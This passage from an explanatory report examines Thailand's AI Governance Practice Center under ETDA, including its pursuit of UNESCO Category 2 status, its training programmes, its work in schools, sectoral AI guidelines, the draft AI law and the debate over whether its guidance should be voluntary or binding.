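The confusion may come from a different title, "UNESCO Regional Partner". According to ETDA, Paetongtarn and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, agreed during the 2025 forum to make the AIGPC a regional partner for applying the Recommendation. Irakli Khodeli, the head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, also welcomed the centre, and UNESCO saw it as a regional hub for building AI skills, according to The Thaiger's *UNESCO: Thailand primed to lead ASEAN AI revolution*. This is a sign of support, but the two leaders cannot grant Category 2 status by agreement between themselves.

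The formal route is much slower. A member state makes a proposal, the Director-General carries out a feasibility study, and UNESCO's Executive Board makes a recommendation. Only the General Conference, where all member states vote, can grant the status, which it does by a resolution placing the centre "under UNESCO's auspices". Mashhad University of Medical Sciences' *UNESCO Category II Center on Health Related Basic Sciences & Human Nutrition*, the website of an Iranian centre with this status, sets out these steps. An existing institution can apply, so ETDA would not have to create a new one. But under the procedure UNESCO (2016) described, the government must state each side's responsibilities and undertake to change the centre's legal status if necessary. That could matter for the AIGPC, which is currently a unit inside a larger agency.

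The General Conference normally meets every two years, and its next regular session is due in late 2027. With its target of early 2028, ETDA is probably assuming a favourable vote at that session and some paperwork afterwards. If the feasibility study or the Board's review runs late, the centre may be delayed until 2029.

Category 2 status would give the AIGPC a formal link to UNESCO and more credibility with neighbouring governments, and might help it attract partners. It would not give the centre authority over Thai hospitals, banks or ministries.

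## How does the centre's work reach Thai organisations, and will its guidance become binding?

The centre reaches organisations through courses, advice, public events and tools they can use themselves. ETDA reports how many people take part, but there is almost no public evidence of what they do differently afterwards. Two proposals could make AI governance compulsory. An ETDA plan would bind state agencies to its guidance, and a national AI law would also cover companies. Neither seems to have been in force by early December 2026.

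### Training and advice

The centre's director, Rojana Lamlert, said in a June 2026 press release carried by Thailand4 that it trains and advises government agencies, companies and universities. It has worked longest with the health sector, through the 2022 partnership and a course for hospital leaders and physicians. Its work with banks, insurers and manufacturers is harder to establish. One of its expert fellows comes from Kasikornbank, and financial firms took part in its 2026 conference. But ETDA does not appear to have published a list of the organisations it has advised in any sector, or described what changed after a consultation.

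The largest training scheme is AI Governance Train the Trainer. ETDA started with 40 trainers and wants the programme to reach 3,000 executives by 2027, according to GovInsider. That is 75 executives per trainer, which a trainer could manage in a few workshops. But ETDA could meet the target even if no organisation sets up an AI council or assesses a chatbot, because the target is based on the number of people reached.

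Spring News reports that ETDA also plans to add impact assessment tools and risk testing to its AI governance work in 2027, alongside training.

### AI Governance Week 2026

The centre's biggest public event so far opened in Bangkok on 29 June 2026 and lasted five days. More than 1,000 people attended in person and more than 24,000 watched online, according to ETDA's press release *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”*. The event had 51 sessions and 77 speakers from 53 organisations.

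The practical sessions included workshops by Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta on checking AI's answers, protecting data and keeping people in control. Others covered red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. TB-CERT, the Thai banks' cybersecurity group, described how financial firms use AI to verify identities, spot unusual transactions and run chatbots, and argued that these firms needed common security standards.

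These attendance figures are good for a specialised subject, but they don't show how long the online audience watched or how many people in the room could change their employer's practice.

### Schools

ETDA has given the most detail about its work in education. Its executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, told the conference that a student had used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's image and then circulated it. After the incident, ETDA began a pilot programme that trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and in a simplified version of its generative AI guidance, GovInsider reports.

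ETDA has also been developing an AI playbook for schools, adapted from UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. Teachers, parents and students worked together to identify what could go wrong when a school adopts AI. The school playbook is probably a version of the Thai AI EIA Playbook for organisations.

The playbook doesn't fit the original incident very well. An impact assessment helps a school decide whether to buy a marking tool, for example, and what safeguards it needs. But a student who wants to humiliate a classmate can use a public image generator that the school never gets to assess. The teacher training is more relevant, because a teacher may be able to discourage such behaviour or respond to it quickly. The school would also need a way for the victim to report the image, and someone responsible for getting it taken down.

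In July 2026 ETDA began work on a broader document, an AI Governance Framework for Education, which would guide schools and technology developers in choosing, building and using AI. To gather comments for it, ETDA held a focus group with UNICEF Thailand, the national institute for science and technology teaching, experts from Silpakorn University and the Office of the Basic Education Commission, which runs most state schools. More than 100 people came, including school heads, teachers, parents and representatives of companies and civil society groups, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ETDA ผนึก 4 พันธมิตร* (2026).

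The Basic Education Commission's involvement may matter more than the size of the meeting, because the commission can distribute a framework to every school it runs, while ETDA has no authority over schools. The pilot's one hundred teachers are a tiny share of the several hundred thousand in Thailand, so it can't reach most classrooms through training alone. ETDA does not appear to have published the finished framework or any results from the schools whose teachers it trained.

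### Have organisations changed what they do?

The best-known Thai survey in this area, ETDA and NSTDA's AI Readiness Measurement 2024, measures organisations' readiness for AI rather than the reach of the centre's work. It found that 73.3% of Thai organisations planned to adopt AI, nearly 20 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Bangkok Post's *Ministers pledge to make Thailand an AI learning hub*. The newspaper gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question.

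The figure is weak evidence of the centre's influence. Organisations in many countries were planning to use AI in 2024, with or without a governance centre, and an organisation can plan to adopt AI without planning to govern it. A rise in planned use without a similar rise in governance would be a reason to worry. Post Today reports that 88% of organisations worldwide use AI, and that only 8% of those have comprehensive AI governance. It gives no separate figure for Thailand.

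No Thai company seems to have published an account of how it applied either guideline and what happened as a result. Some may well have applied them without saying so, since an organisation has little reason to announce that it has set up an internal committee.

ETDA could check fairly cheaply whether its executive training changes how organisations govern AI. It could ask participants, before the course and a year later, whether their organisation has a list of its AI systems, someone responsible for each and a way to report errors. Comparing their answers with those of executives still waiting for a place would help to separate the effect of the course from the general spread of AI governance.

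### Rules from other regulators

Thai financial firms now have much more AI guidance than they did in 2022, but most of it comes from their own regulators. The Bank of Thailand issued AI risk management guidelines on 12 September 2025 for banks, other financial institutions and payment providers. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025) explains that boards and senior managers are accountable for decisions that involve AI. Under the guidelines, human oversight should be stronger where the risk is higher, for example in approving loans. Customers should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to contact a member of staff instead.

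Parts of the central bank's document look a lot like ETDA's guidelines. Both tell organisations to set a risk appetite and manage AI from design onwards, and both suggest retrieval-augmented generation to reduce invented answers. But these ideas are common in international guidance, and the law firm's account doesn't link the document to the centre. Post Today likewise credits the Bank of Thailand and TB-CERT with tightening the requirements for AI in financial transactions, and says the centre leads work on the draft law and general guidelines.

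The National Cyber Security Agency published an AI security guideline on 1 October 2025. It covers threats such as prompt injection and training data poisoning, and recommends regular inspections, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI Alert*. It refers to ISO/IEC 23894, the risk standard ETDA also recommends, which again suggests a shared source more than influence from the centre.

Organisations also have more reason to follow a supervisor's guideline than an adviser's. The Bank of Thailand already inspects banks, so a bank that ignores its guidance can expect questions, but it can expect no response from ETDA for ignoring ETDA's guidance.

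### The proposal for state agencies

ETDA can make its guidance binding most quickly for government bodies. In late June 2026 Chaichana said that the voluntary guideline, once approved, would become mandatory for every state agency that uses AI. ETDA hoped to start enforcing it in the following months, GovInsider reported, citing the Bangkok Post.

The text in question is probably the executive guideline. Tanaset writes that the National Digital Economy and Society Committee, which sets national digital policy, approved that guideline on 29 June, the day of Chaichana's speech. It's unclear whether this was the approval Chaichana was waiting for. Thai governments often bind their agencies through a Cabinet resolution, so the committee's decision may have been a step towards one. No such resolution seems to have appeared, and ETDA has not announced a date for agencies to comply.

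ETDA does not appear to have proposed any sanctions either. An agency that broke the rules might have to explain itself to its ministry or to auditors, but a fine would only move public money from one government account to another. Publishing which agencies comply might work better than fines.

The executive guideline would also need some rewriting to work as a rule, because it lets each organisation set its own limits on risk. ETDA could make a few parts compulsory, such as naming a responsible official and telling citizens when they are dealing with AI, and leave the rest as guidance.

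### The draft AI law

The second route, an AI law, is slower and would reach much further. ETDA presented principles for the law on 2 May 2025, after a lull of about two years. It said the earlier drafts had followed the EU's model and needed to suit Thailand better, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025). The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reported that ETDA meant to take the law to the Cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, ETDA published a new draft a year later and held a public consultation from 9 July to 14 August 2026.

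The two versions differ in important ways, judging by summaries from law firms and Tanaset:

| | 2025 principles | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of AI that face rules | Prohibited and high-risk AI, on lists that regulators would write later | Prohibited AI, high-risk AI, AI that needs a licence, and AI with transparency duties, such as chatbots and deepfakes |
| Who oversees the law | The AI Governance Center, with sectoral regulators | A national AI committee, with enforcement powers for ETDA |
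| Liability for harm | A provider may be liable if it fell short of the expected standard and this caused harm | Strict and joint liability |
| Main sanctions | Orders to stop, blocking of online services, seizure of products | Suspension of services, product recalls |

The 2025 principles left the lists of prohibited and high-risk AI mainly to sectoral regulators, because a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than ETDA does. The centre would coordinate these regulators. The central enforcement agency would also cover fields that have no regulator.

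ETDA received comments from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. They generally supported the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but some doubted that sectoral regulators were ready for their role, The Thaiger reported. The regulators of banks, insurers, securities firms and digital asset businesses had issued AI guidelines by March 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, but the doubt seems fair outside finance. If the health regulator takes three more years to produce a high-risk list, hospitals could go without one until then, because the central agency was only supposed to step in where a sector had no regulator.

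The 2026 draft would give some of this work to a national committee. Tanaset calls the committee new, while Digital Policy Alert's *Thailand* describes the draft as designating an existing one. The most likely explanation is that the National AI Committee, which now coordinates policy, would gain legal powers. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the committee could set compulsory contract terms for AI services sold to government or critical infrastructure agencies, and require some data to be processed in Thailand. State bodies would have to carry out ethical impact assessments and list their AI systems in a public register.

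Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the draft would apply to developers, providers, online platforms and organisations that use AI, including foreign ones. Its change on liability could matter most to people harmed by AI. If software missed a tumour, the patient would probably have to show under the 2025 approach that someone had been careless, which is difficult when the patient can't see how the software works. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Joint liability generally lets the patient claim the full amount from any of the parties responsible, who can then settle their shares among themselves. These rules would also give a small hospital a strong reason to be cautious about buying AI.

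The Act wouldn't by itself make the centre's two guidelines binding. Organisations' legal duties would come from the Act and the rules issued under it. The 2025 principles gave ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as examples of the risk management that providers of high-risk AI would need, so a company that had followed only ETDA's guidelines might still need to do more to comply.

The Cabinet would have to approve the law in principle, and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, would have to check the text before parliament could pass it. On 20 October 2026 the Cabinet reviewed 39 bills that it had already approved. Seven had not yet reached parliament, and none of those was an AI bill, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). The newspaper named only some of the other 32, but the AI bill is very unlikely to have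 been among them because its consultation had closed just two months earlier. In mid-November Post Today still described the law as a draft that ETDA was pushing forward.

### Should the guidance stay voluntary?

ETDA argues for flexibility because sectors differ. Chaichana compared AI governance to a traditional Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. The digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, added the economic argument that governance creates trust, and people who trust AI are more willing to use it. Both spoke at a conference where ETDA was also promoting mandatory rules for state agencies, so neither was arguing against all binding rules.

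Others want the government to go slowly. Pochara Naripthaphan argued in September 2026 that Thailand needed a framework but had no reason to rush into a strict law. He said it should apply existing laws first and set standards according to the level of risk, as Post Today reported in *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026).

Rights groups reply that existing law leaves people exposed. In *Balancing progress and human rights*, a report for the Manushya Foundation, Linis-Dinco (2024) called for a dedicated AI law and for human rights assessments before every deployment. She pointed out that the data protection law barely covers automated systems and exempts data that the state collects for national security or public safety. She also criticised the national AI ethics guideline for relying on voluntary adherence and for being drafted without workers' representatives. Her criticism of voluntary adherence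 applies equally to ETDA's two later guidelines.

The argument about sectors is a good reason to give banks and schools different rules, but not to make those rules voluntary. The Bank of Thailand could require lenders to explain automated refusals without requiring anything of schools. The argument about trust may even favour enforceable rights, since borrowers have more reason to trust a lending system if they can challenge its decisions.

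Binding rules would be a burden, though, especially for small firms. Touchapon Kraisingkorn, who heads AI Labs at the Thai technology company Amity, suggested defining high-risk AI by objective measures, such as the number of users and the potential damage, with lighter requirements for smaller businesses. This would answer part of the objection to a strict law, because a shop with a chatbot that recommends shoes would have little to do, while a lender that refuses thousands of applications a day would face serious duties.

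The 2025 principles listed three rights as under consideration for people affected by AI: to know when an organisation uses it, to get an explanation of its decision and to contest that decision. ETDA was considering limiting these rights to high-risk AI. If the final law omits these rights, someone refused a loan could be left with liability rules that help only after provable harm.

### Can ETDA both advise and oversee?

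ETDA already both advises and regulates digital platforms. It calls itself a "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator", and under the digital platform decree it has designated 21 online marketplaces that must verify sellers and products. Many regulators publish advice on the rules they enforce, and an office that has helped hospitals with AI will probably write more realistic rules than one without that experience.

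The centre needs organisations to be candid if it is to advise them well, and they may be less candid with an office that can punish them. An insurer that discovers its claims software treats some customers unfairly might ask the centre for help today, because the centre can't punish it. If the same office could suspend the software, the insurer's lawyers might tell it to keep quiet. ETDA might also hesitate to condemn a system that its own experts had approved.

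The 2025 principles would have made the centre responsible for overseeing the law as well as for guidance, pilot projects and sandboxes. A company that acted in good faith in a sandbox would have been protected from penalties for harm during the trial, though anyone harmed could still sue. Companies that consult the centre outside a sandbox would need similar protection, through a rule on what advisers may pass to investigators.

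The 2026 draft gives enforcement powers to ETDA, which could keep its advisers and investigators in separate units. Leaving most enforcement to sectoral regulators would further reduce the conflict between advising and enforcing, if those regulators have enough staff. The centre could then continue advising hospitals and banks without also deciding whether to shut down their systems.
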